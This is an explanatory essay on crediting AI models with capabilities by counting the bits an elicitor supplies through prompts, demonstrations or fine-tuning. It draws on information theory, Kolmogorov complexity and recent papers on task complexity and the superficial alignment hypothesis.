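# Counting the information supplied by the elicitor when attributing a capability to an AI model

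## Eliciting a capability and measuring information in bits

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word or word fragment. Its developers do not program in a list of abilities, so they find out what it can do by setting it tasks and scoring the answers. The score depends on both the model and how the tester presents the task. Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform a task by rewording the task, showing the model examples or training it further. This raises the question of how much of the performance to credit to the model and how much to the person who elicited it.

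Suppose a model solves 4 of 100 school word problems when a tester pastes in each problem. The tester rewords the request to ask for the steps and then a number on the last line, and the model solves 60. The tester then returns to the original wording but puts five solved problems before each new one, and the model solves 63. Finally, the tester trains the same model further on 10,000 problems with written solutions, and the new version solves 65 with no help in the prompt. In which of these cases could the model do the problems all along?

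The reworded request is easy to judge. It contains no arithmetic and no hint about any particular problem, so whatever the model used to solve the problems was already in its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. Most people would probably judge the five solved problems the same way, though less firmly, since a solution can show a method as well as a format. We can't tell from the score of 65 whether the ten thousand solutions taught the model most of what it needed or only did what the rewording did, with far more text.

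The elicitor is whoever prompts, trains or otherwise adapts a model to get a performance from it. The elicitor unlocks an ability if the model already had it, and teaches the ability if the model lacked it. A latent ability is one that the model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Li and Liu (2026) use different terms in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, calling unlocking "capability elicitation" and teaching "capability creation". They draw the line between them at what a model can practically produce with a finite budget of sampling and search. Testing only whether an output is possible would be useless, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text.

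Sometimes the set-up shows whether training taught a model a capability or elicited one it already had. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation via fine-tuning* describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that can sort texts into positive and negative when asked. When asked only to "evaluate" each text, with no mention of sentiment, the model failed. After further training on 256 labelled tweets, it gave the wanted labels under the same vague instruction, and it also did so in French, which the training set did not contain. The model could already classify sentiment, so the tweets mainly taught it which question to answer.

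Usually nobody knows in advance whether a model already has a capability, and a low first score does little to settle the question. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two snapshots from the training of OLMo, an openly published language model. Both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same further training, which rewarded each correct answer, the best run from one snapshot reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Mao and colleagues connect the problem to an older dispute about probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity to find out what the network represents. The dispute is over whether a successful probe has found knowledge in the network or has learned the task from its own training labels.

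### What depends on the answer

Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before deciding on further training or release, and according to *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), the major labs plan to use fine-tuning in those tests. If a model succeeds after some amount of fine-tuning, the tester has to decide what that shows about the original model. This matters because, according to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), people with limited resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, which can take very little data and computing power, while having to teach the model an ability is a higher and more predictable barrier. For example, if ten examples are enough to get a working cyberattack out of a model whose weights are public, anyone who downloads it is close to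 having one, whereas an attacker who needs 10,000 solutions written by specialists has to find the specialists first.

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper on measuring how much usable information a model absorbs in training, reports many cases in which a few bits in a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

People who study post-training, the stage in which companies improve a model after its initial training on text, disagree about the same question. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies what the base model already contains, much as a Formula 1 team makes its car faster over a season on the same chassis and engine. Its author's group raised one model's average score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the initial training unchanged. Other results look more like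 teaching. For example, performance kept improving with up to 14.3 million training examples from OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset. The author answers that most of the gain came early, but concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

### How an elicitor adapts a model

A prompt is the text a model receives before it writes its answer. Rewording the prompt can greatly change the model's score without changing its weights.

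Demonstrations are solved examples that the elicitor puts in the prompt. The weights again do not change, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that demonstrations work partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task rather than a different one.

In supervised fine-tuning, the elicitor collects inputs paired with the desired outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make those outputs more probable.

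Reinforcement learning needs no written answers. The model produces several attempts at each problem, an automatic checker or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

Li and Liu argue, I think rightly, that fine-tuning on examples can create new abilities and that reinforcement learning can merely bring out old ones. The examples may come from a stronger model and contain solutions that the model being trained would never have found. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for straying far from the original model, in which case it may only make a rare behaviour common.

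### The risk of crediting every model with every ability

According to Harding and Sharadin, practitioners work with a definition on which a model can do a task if it reliably does the task under at least some conditions. This definition is attractive because a model that fails when badly prompted can still count as having the capability. But if the conditions can include fine-tuning, a model would count as able to do almost any task.

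Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved a version of this for LoRA, a popular and cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared narrow dimension is its rank. For simple fully connected networks, and under mild assumptions, corrections of sufficient rank can turn a frozen network into an exact copy of any chosen smaller one. The frozen network can even have random weights. The rank that suffices is

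rank = width of the frozen network × (depth of the target ÷ depth of the frozen network).

For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the list of numbers that represents each word fragment) is enough to match a target of the same size. A network of random numbers can therefore "be fine-tuned" to do whatever a trained network does, in the sense that suitable corrections exist. The theorem does not show whether training would find them.

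The formula shows that the ability comes from the elicitor. For a frozen network 50 layers deep and 1,000 units wide, and a target of the same width with 10 layers, it gives a rank of 200. Each correction consists of two matrices of 1,000 by 200, or 400,000 numbers, so the 50 corrections together hold 20 million. The target network has 10 million weights, so the elicitor has supplied twice as many numbers as it would take to write out the target from scratch.

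Prompts raise the same problem. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a single fixed transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt spells out a program in a simple instruction set, and the transformer executes it, recording each step in its output. This is a mathematical construction and does not show that any commercial model behaves this way, but it does show that "some prompt makes it work" can be true of a system that contributes nothing specific to the task.

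Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that is told to output 57 whatever the question, then asked for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model should still answer 57 if the 23 is changed to 24, and nobody would call that addition. They treat a fine-tuned network as a different model because they think tuning and training differ only in degree, but they accept that success after very little tuning is indirect evidence about the original model.

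In the extreme cases, the elicitor supplied the solution. One proposal is therefore to credit the model with an ability only to the extent that the information needed for the task did not come from the elicitor. This requires a way to measure information. The length of the elicitor's contribution is a poor measure because, as Pass (2026) points out in *The Value of a Prompt*, a short hint can be decisive while a long prompt can be irrelevant or even harmful.

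### Shannon's measure: information as surprise

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication measures the information in an outcome by its probability. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and less likely outcomes carry more.

If a model is guessing at random on a multiple-choice question with four options, it gives each option 25%, and the correct answer carries −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. If the model puts 90% on the correct option, the answer carries only 0.15 bits, because the model already expected it. If it puts 90% on a wrong option and divides the rest evenly, the correct one has a probability of 3.3% and carries 4.9 bits.

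These figures are also code lengths. Two people who share a copy of the model can agree on a code that uses short codewords for answers to which the model assigns high probability and long ones for the rest. The best such code uses about −log₂ p bits for an answer of probability p. An answer can take a fraction of a bit on average when the sender encodes many answers together. The correct answers to 1,000 questions take 2,000 bits with a model at chance, and about 152 bits with a model that always puts 90% on the correct option.

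Entropy is the average code length when outcomes follow the same probabilities as the code:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

Cross-entropy is the average when outcomes follow one distribution, P, and the code rests on another, Q:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x).

Cross-entropy is never smaller than entropy, and the difference is the average number of extra bits needed because the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model always puts 90% on its favourite option and 3.3% on each of the others, but the favourite is correct only 70% of the time. The cross-entropy is about 1.58 bits per question. If the model instead put 70% on the favourite, matching its accuracy, and 10% on each of the others, the cross-entropy would be 1.36 bits.

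Language-model training uses the same quantity. As Donoway and colleagues explain, the cross-entropy loss on a training example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output, which is that output's code length. Software usually computes this loss with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. A model that predicts answers better therefore also compresses them better. The information in a training label also depends on the model, so the same correct answer can carry 2 bits for one model and 0.15 for another that was already likely to produce it.

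### Kolmogorov's measure: the shortest program

Shannon's measure requires a probability for each outcome. In 1965 Andrei Kolmogorov published a measure that applies directly to a single object, such as a text or a file. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

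Conditional complexity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, not counting the length of y. Let y be the record of coin tosses and x the same record backwards. Describing x without y takes about a million bits, but describing it with y takes only a short instruction to reverse the order. The difference, K(x) − K(x | y), is the number of bits by which y shortens the description of x. Pass uses this classical quantity as a starting point for valuing a prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to whole tasks, with a model's weights in place of y.

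The definition has two difficulties. The first is that K is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm returns its value for every x. Someone who finds a 5,000-bit program that outputs x knows that the complexity of x is at most 5,000 bits, but has no general way to rule out a shorter program, so practical estimates are upper bounds.

The second is that program length depends on the machine, or equivalently the programming language. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant that is the same for every x, because a program for one general-purpose machine will run on another if an interpreter precedes it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues choose the Python interpreter together with its libraries, so library code doesn't count toward program length. A constant of thousands of bits hardly matters for a file of several gigabytes, but it could be much larger than the difference between two short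 prompts.

Pass uses the language model itself as the machine, which removes the first difficulty and settles the second by stipulation. A "program" is then a string of bits that fixes the random choices the model makes while writing, and so forces a particular output. For a model that answers without a separate stage of reasoning, the shortest such program is less than 2 bits longer than −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that output. The two measures are therefore nearly equal, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute the Shannon figure directly.

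## The proposal to credit the model only with what the elicitor did not supply

Kolmogorov's measure turns the proposal into an argument whose premises can be checked one at a time. The argument starts from the amount of information a task needs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe a task by its possible inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. The task complexity, C, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen average score. The program may read only the question, so it cannot look things up or call a language model. Conditional task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it may also read a given model's weights, which do not count toward its length.

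The argument then runs as follows:

1. Reaching the chosen score takes at least C bits.
2. The adapted model reaches that score.
3. The elicitor supplied at most b bits in adapting it.
4. So the original model held at least C − b of the bits the task needs, up to a constant.

The step to the conclusion is valid. Suppose someone writes out the model's weights as briefly as possible, appends the elicitor's b bits, and adds some code to run the two together. The result is a self-contained program that reaches the score, so it cannot be shorter than C. If the weights take m bits and the connecting code takes c, then

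C ≤ m + b + c, and therefore m ≥ C − b − c.

This is not very informative by itself, because m covers everything in the weights. A model with 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each occupies 112 billion bits, and it clearly holds more than a few thousand bits of information. The proposal needs only the part that is relevant to the task, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues define as the task complexity minus the conditional task complexity. The elicitor's contribution is one program that works when the weights are given, so the conditional complexity is at most about b and the difference is at least about C − b. If the shortest unaided program were 1,000,000 bits long and the elicitor got the same score with 4,000 bits, having the model would shorten the program by at least 996,000 bits.

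The third premise requires counting everything the elicitor does. For example, an elicitor who samples 16 answers to each question and submits the correct one also supplies information. That choice can supply 4 bits per question, twice the 2 bits needed to name one of four options.

### How much information does a task need?

The first premise is the weak one because it requires a lower limit on C, and finding programs gives only upper limits. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that any fixed set of axioms can establish lower limits on the complexity of particular objects only up to some fixed size. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate an upper limit on conditional complexity but do not try to measure the saving, because that would require finding the shortest program that does the task without any trained model. They chose tasks for which a high C was plausible.

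How hard a task looks is a poor guide to how much credit a model can get for doing it. A Python program of 57 characters can find the numbers in "What is 23 + 34?" and print their sum. At 8 bits per character, this limits the credit for adding to 456 bits, however the model does it. A fairly short program can also play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end. It would never finish in practice, but the limit depends on the program's length, not its running time. A model that plays like a grandmaster after some prompting might therefore get almost no credit.

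### Arbitrary facts, where the argument is rigorous

C is known when the answers have no pattern. Suppose 10,000 names are each paired with a four-digit number drawn at random. Each number carries log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, so the whole list carries 132,877 bits. There are far fewer short programs than possible lists, so the chance that a random list has a program more than 20 bits shorter than this is less than one in a million.

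Suppose a model saw this list in training but fails when asked for the numbers. A 2,000-bit prompt then gets it to give all 10,000 correctly. The model must have held at least about 130,900 bits of the list, and the prompt supplied at most 1.5% of the information needed. Even getting 90% of the numbers right would take about 115,000 bits.

Shannon's measure gives the same result without the constant. Write F for the list, W for the model's weights and E for whatever the elicitor adds. The mutual information I(F; W) is the average number of bits by which knowing W shortens a description of F. Since E is at most b bits long,

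I(F; W, E) = I(F; W) + I(F; E | W) ≤ I(F; W) + b.

The model's answers depend only on W and E, so by the data-processing inequality they carry no more information about F than W and E do together. If every answer is right, they carry all C bits, so I(F; W) is at least C − b.

The same reasoning covers the opposite case, in which the model held none of the information. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on language models that update their own weights, uses synthetic facts generated after the base model's release, so the base model cannot have contained them. The updated model recalled 4,130 of the 10,000 facts presented. At 11.9 bits each, that is about 49,000 bits, all of which came from the new data. Some real facts that postdate a model's release are predictable from older ones, so a researcher using real facts would have to argue that the model could not have contained them.

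A model may already contain partial information about codes that look arbitrary. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning on entries from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue that gives each medical abnormality an identifier. The strongest predictor of fast learning was whether the model already held some trace of an abnormality-identifier pair that it did not reliably produce when always choosing its most probable next word. In the four-digit example, if the model already gives the number a probability of 1 in 8, the elicitor supplies 3 bits instead of 13.3.

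### Answer keys and unseen questions

Nobody knows C for most tests, but the size of the answer key puts an upper limit on it. The key to 1,000 four-option questions, with the right options placed at random, takes 2,000 bits. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, count English at about 1 bit per character, so a 4,000-bit prompt is roughly a page and a half of text and could hold every answer twice. C is then at most about 2,000 bits and b is 4,000, so by this argument the model gets no credit even if it answers every question correctly. The prompt may not contain the answers, but the score isn't enough to rule out that it does.

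With a million questions, the answer key takes 2,000,000 bits, and the same prompt could hold about 0.2% of it, or 2,000 answers. A model that copied those and guessed the rest would score 25.15%, compared with 25% for guessing every answer.

A cunning elicitor could do somewhat better by spreading the bits thinly. Imagine an enormous numbered collection of random answer keys that the model can regenerate from their numbers. The elicitor looks for the key that happens to agree best with the real one, and the prompt gives only its number. Arora and Zhang's theorem limits what this can achieve. They were studying how far researchers' scores become inflated when everyone reuses the same test. With high probability, the gap between a system's error rate on the test and its true error rate is at most about

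√(2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × k ÷ N),

where k is the length of the system's description in bits, N the number of test questions and p the true error rate. (I have left out a small term for the level of confidence.) The proof is a counting argument. Any one system is unlikely to be very lucky on a test it has not seen, and there are only about 2ᵏ systems with descriptions of k bits. For a guesser with p = 0.75, a 4,000-bit prompt and a million questions, the limit is 3.2 percentage points. With 1,000 questions the formula gives more than 100 points, which is no limit at all.

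Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for text prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. A prompt's performance on a sample of questions carries over to new ones only if the sample is larger than the prompt is long, and apart from some small quantities this is also enough. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) derives tight limits on the error of prompted image classifiers on unseen images by counting the possible prompts. Weighting the prompts by their probability under a language model, so that natural wording takes fewer bits, tightens the limits further.

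The proposal is difficult to apply to small samples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible prompts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt's length. A prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry 780 bits, which is more than enough to encode the 200-bit answer key to 100 four-option questions.

The elicitor should finish the prompt before anyone draws the test questions. Nobody then needs to count the prompt's bits, because a prompt written without seeing the questions or their answers can match the answer key only by luck, however long it is.

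Held-out questions do not remove everything the elicitor supplied, though. A prompt that states the formula for compound interest will help just as much on new problems as on old ones. A long answer key also does not show that the task is complex. The key to a million questions of the form "Which of these four numbers is largest?" is 2,000,000 bits long, but a one-line program can answer them all. A large test with unseen questions can therefore rule out a supplied list of answers, but it cannot show whether the method came from the elicitor or the model.

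### Threshold, degree or ratio

"Only to the extent that" can mean at least three things, and they can give different verdicts on the same experiment.

On a threshold reading, the model has the ability if the elicitor needed no more than some fixed number of bits. A threshold of zero would be useless, since even a plain instruction carries some bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues formalize this reading by calling a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if its conditional complexity at score δ is at most b. They say there is no principled way to choose b and δ, and they study the whole curve of program length against score instead. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a yes or a no, and could set the threshold by estimating how many bits a likely attacker could supply.

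The degree reading gives the model a share of the credit, (C − b) ÷ C, or zero if b is larger than C. In the example of the 10,000 numbers, the share is at least 98.5%. I think this reading is closest to what the proposal says, but for a given b the share depends entirely on C. With a 4,000-bit prompt, the model gets 99.6% of the credit if the task needs a million bits and 20% if it needs 5,000. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a safety use, measuring how much a model's published weights reduce the complexity of a dangerous task. If the reduction is small, releasing the weights does not make the task easier in their sense. This use has the same problem, because calculating the reduction also requires knowing C.

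Another option, which does not require C, is to divide the supplied bits by the points of performance gained. Donoway and colleagues use related rates, dividing the information a model absorbs in training by the number of examples or of trainable parameters. Such rates are easy to compute and useful for comparing methods, but a low ratio of bits to points does not show that the model had the ability. Suppose the correct answer to every question on a test is "yes", and a 40-bit instruction to say "yes" takes a model from 0 to 100%. That is 0.4 bits per point, whereas the prompt that brought out the 10,000 numbers used 20 bits per point. The ratio makes the first model look fifty times better, although its task needs fewer than 100 bits and the other model held 130,900. The ratio also changes with the starting score, because the last few points often take far more bits than the first.

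### What to count from

C also depends on what the program can use without it being counted. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not count library code. They note that someone could abuse this rule by putting a whole solution into a library, and say that they did not do so.

Even if library code is not counted, a program that starts from a bare computer has to parse the English in a school word problem before it can do any arithmetic. Much of the credit that a model gets from C − b on such problems may therefore be for knowing English. A tester who cares only about the mathematics could let the program use a small language model that reads well but calculates badly, and count only the additional bits the program needs.

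Another possible baseline is an untrained network of the same design, which separates what training put into the weights from what the architecture provides. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried their methods on randomly initialised networks, and their best score on school mathematics was 1.1%. This suggests that the architecture alone provides little, but failing to find a short program that does better does not prove that none exists. The argument also gives the right result for the earlier example, in which low-rank corrections turn a random network into a copy of a trained one. The corrections are larger than the network they reproduce, so there is nothing to credit to the random weights.

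Arora and Zhang faced the same question when they measured descriptions of image classifiers. They imagined a referee who knows everything discovered before the test set was created and nothing discovered since, and asked how many bits this referee would need to reproduce a published result. For the image classifier ResNet-152, the referee would need 426 bits if they already knew the recipe for its predecessor AlexNet, and 729 bits if they didn't. Both figures are valid, so a claim about supplied bits has to state what prior knowledge it assumes.

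### Chollet's discount for priors and experience

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) used program length to discount skill some years before these papers. He worried that developers can get a high score by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. According to ARC Prize, the organisation behind a puzzle benchmark based on his definition of intelligence, an unlimited supply of either hides how well the system generalises by itself.

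Leaving out the weights for different tasks and courses of training, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

The three quantities after "skill reached" are shares of the length of the shortest solution to the task. Priors are the share that the system's initial state provides. Experience is the relevant information the system receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share that remains even with the shortest program that fits the training examples.

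Chollet's priors are essentially the saving that Vergara-Browne and colleagues define, divided by C. The proposal gives a model credit for this saving, but Chollet's measure has priors in the denominator, so they lower the score. Suppose system A starts with 90% of a solution and receives another 5% in training, while system B starts with 10% and receives 50%. If they reach the same skill at the same generalisation difficulty, B scores about 1.6 times as high as A, although A had more of the ability before training.

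Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, whereas the proposal is about which skills it already has. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that this efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. The dispute hardly matters for attributing a capability, because a system that already knows how to do something dangerous is dangerous even if it learns slowly.

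### Changing the question instead of counting bits

Harding and Sharadin deal with misleading prompts without measuring information. On their conditional analysis, a model can do a task if there are background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling answers, under which its output is reliably correct across questions when it is "trying" to do the task. "Trying" means that the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task, and the account does not require models to have intentions.

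Their behavioural test for trying is to change the input. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when only the wording changes. The answer to "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" fails the first half because it stays 57 when the numbers in the sum change. The tester can confirm that the model is only repeating the dictated number by changing that number and checking whether the output changes to match.

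Another example in the paper is a model that is told to give a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to say 57. Here the test fails in the other direction, because replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" may change the model's answer even though the sum is the same.

Counting bits supports the same conclusion. For a single question, the instruction contains the whole answer. But "output 57" gives the correct sum for only 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, or less than 0.5%. The same problem can arise with prompts that don't openly dictate an answer. Yu and colleagues prove that when a prompt is much longer than the task, a transformer will with high probability copy one answer from the prompt for every question of the same length that ends in the same token.

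The two approaches differ on prompts that help without giving the answer. Harding and Sharadin require only that some suitable conditions exist, so a helpful prompt counts much like good lighting for someone inspecting a vase. They think a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning raises the model's chance of success when it tries, and they still attribute the ability to the model. To compare models fairly, they would give each one the conditions in which it does best. They exclude prompts from which a model merely repeats the answer, because it is then not trying to do the task, but they do not give the model less credit when a prompt explains how to do it.

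This is too generous in the extreme case. The fixed transformer that Qiu and colleagues constructed can add if the prompt spells out a program for adding. Its answer changes when the numbers change, so it passes the test, and it would pass for any other computable task with the right program in the prompt. It therefore has all of these abilities under the existential clause. A bit count shows that the prompt contains a complete program for the task, so there is nothing specific to the task left to credit to the transformer.

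A more ordinary version of the problem arises because Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from questions to inputs. The strategy could be a script that works out each sum and writes "output 58" when the question is 24 + 34. The final answer then changes correctly with the question. A tester using their method would expose the trick only by thinking to change the dictated number separately from the sum. Anyone counting supplied bits would have to include the script, which does the addition.

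Harding and Sharadin's test works better in other cases, such as when a model has memorised a benchmark during training. The elicitor then supplies nothing, so C − b gives the model full credit for the answer key. The information was indeed in the model, but this does not show that the model can do the task. Harding and Sharadin cite a study which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so its success on them was poor evidence of causal reasoning. They also cite BERT, an earlier language model that scored well on a test of logical inference largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples built so that the shortcuts gave wrong answers. Counting the bits supplied by the elicitor would not have revealed either problem.

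Changing the question also works for simple skills, where C is too small for the subtraction to be very informative. Addition needs at most 456 bits, and a few worked examples in the prompt could supply that many, but a tester can still vary the numbers and check whether the model adds them correctly.

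## Measuring the shortest program that adapts a model to a task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the elicitor's contribution by writing programs that adapt open language models to a task, then recording each program's length and score. Some programs contain a prompt, others training examples or trained weights. Measuring length in bits puts all three on one scale.

### Tasks, scores and programs

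In the paper's notation, a program P for a task T receives inputs x with probabilities p, and a function S scores each answer. In school mathematics, S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program's score is the average:

score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))].

If δ is the chosen score and θ stands for a model's weights, the quantities from the previous section are

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest P with score(P) ≥ δ,

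C(T, δ | θ) = the same length when P may also read θ,

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ).

The proposal credits the model with the information it holds about the task. This amount cannot fall below zero by more than a small constant, because a program can ignore the weights.

The shortest program that reaches 90% can't be shorter than the shortest one that reaches 80%, because any program that reaches 90% also reaches 80%. The extra length needed for each additional point varies a great deal, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues draw a length-performance curve for each model and task. The curve consists of the programs for which they found no other program that was both shorter and higher-scoring.

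Every program on the curve gives only an upper bound on the conditional complexity, which, like Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) traces the uncomputability to the halting problem. Some programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so nobody can rule out every shorter program by running it.

### Compressing text with the model itself

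A program that contains a prompt or training examples has to store text. The model's weights don't count toward the program's length, so the program can store the text in compressed form and use the model to decompress it. The technique is arithmetic coding, which turns a whole sequence into a single number between 0 and 1, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains.

The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens (words or word fragments), giving each a share equal to its probability under the model. It keeps the share of the actual first token, divides that share among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 90%, the final interval has a width of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.1125. Any number inside it identifies the text, and writing one down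 takes about −log₂ 0.1125 = 3.2 bits. A decoder with the same model recovers the tokens in order by making the same divisions and finding which share contains the number at each step.

For a text of n tokens, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the approximate length as

Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th token and the sum runs over all n of them. A text that the model already predicts therefore costs almost nothing. A worked solution of 100 tokens takes less than 2 bits if the model gives each token 99%, but 200 bits if it gives each token 25%.

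This measure suits the credit rule because it depends on how probable the solution already was under the model. An elicitor who shows the model a solution it would very probably have written anyway adds almost no information. The elicitor adds much more if the solution uses a method to which the model assigns a very low probability. Counting examples or characters of text would not capture this difference.

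The elicitor's count also includes bits for surprising details that have nothing to do with the task. A name picked at random from 1,000 equally likely ones adds about 10 bits to a word problem but doesn't help solve it. Such details make the count too high, which is acceptable for an upper limit.

### Programs made from data, weights and prompts

To make a program from training data, Vergara-Browne and colleagues fine-tune the model on a subset of the available examples, one batch at a time. Before each training step, they use the model to compress the next batch and add the result to the program. When the program runs, it unpacks each batch and trains the model on it before unpacking the next, until it has repeated all the training. It then uses the fine-tuned model to answer the test questions. The program has to rebuild both the questions and the solutions in the training examples, so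 the count includes both.

Another kind of program stores the result of training instead of the data. The researchers train a LoRA adapter, the set of low-rank corrections described earlier, and write its numbers into the program at 16 bits each. They also use a variant called Bayesian-LoRA, which learns the rank of each correction and how precisely to store its numbers. These programs are long because even a small adapter contains many numbers. A rank-1 correction to a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers, which take up 131,072 bits at 16 bits each.

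Each prompt program stores a prompt that has been compressed using the model. The prompt contains a few solved examples and, in some cases, an explanation of the task. The program decompresses the prompt and places it before every test question, without changing the model's weights.

Each program also includes a short Python script, which takes 3,704 bits for a prompt program and 2,952 bits for running the model with no prompt. To save time, Vergara-Browne and colleagues calculated the length of the compressed text from the model's probabilities instead of producing the files. This should make little difference, because arithmetic coding comes very close to the calculated length.

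### How far a few thousand bits go

The experiments used three open models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. In the main experiments, each model had completed only the first stage of pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. There were three tasks:

- GSM8K, a set of school word problems, scored by the share of correct final answers. The training examples came from MetaMath, an extended version of the GSM8K training set with 395,000 examples.
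- English-to-French translation from the FLORES-200 dataset, scored by BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference translation.
- IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, such as a minimum number of words.

With an empty prompt, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit (545-byte) program raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy to 72.2%. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU.

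Most of these bits probably encode Python code. The best programs at the shortest lengths were mostly prompt programs, and if these two are also prompt programs, the Python script accounts for 3,704 bits of each. That leaves 654 bits for the mathematics prompt and 288 for the translation prompt. At roughly 1 bit per character of English, 654 bits would hold one or two short worked problems. A prompt that short can show the model what kind of answer the tester wants, and perhaps how to lay out the steps, but it can hardly contain a general method for solving word problems.

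Higher scores took much longer programs, as these examples show. All the models are pre-trained only.

| Model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 5 million bits | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B, IFEval | 25 million bits | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

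The last three rows give the best score for that model and task, and the length at which the curve levels off. For Olmo3-32B, raising the score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long, and even the longest programs did not score substantially higher.

On the length-performance curve, the best short programs used prompts, the best medium-length ones were made from training data, and the best long ones stored weights. Someone who tried only one of these methods could therefore greatly overestimate the complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give the example of a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who counted knowledge as superficial only if a model could use it after its output layer alone was trained, and found that mathematical reasoning did not qualify. But output-layer training produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so its failure is weak evidence of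 how much information the model needed.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Vergara-Browne and colleagues developed the measure to clarify the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that later training mainly selects a style or format. In their version of the hypothesis, a short program can bring a pre-trained model to a high score on many complex tasks of practical interest. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, had found that performance keeps rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law. This finding conflicts with the hypothesis only if a few examples are supposed to bring out everything a model can do. Because the new definition specifies a target score, a model can need only a short program to reach 72% on a task but a long one to reach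 80%.

### Untrained, pre-trained and post-trained models

Vergara-Browne and colleagues drew the curves for the same models before any training, after pre-training and after post-training, to see which stage makes short programs possible. Pre-training raised Olmo3-7B's best score from 1.1% to 67.6% on GSM8K and from 26.6% to 68.5% on IFEval. The untrained model probably reached 26.6% on IFEval because a text can meet some of the instructions, such as one to avoid commas, without making sense.

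A random network needs no stored weights because a library function can generate it from a short seed. A program that adapts one is therefore self-contained, and its length is an upper limit on the complexity of the task without a trained model. A score of 26.6% on IFEval requires no pre-training, so only performance above that is evidence of what pre-training contributed.

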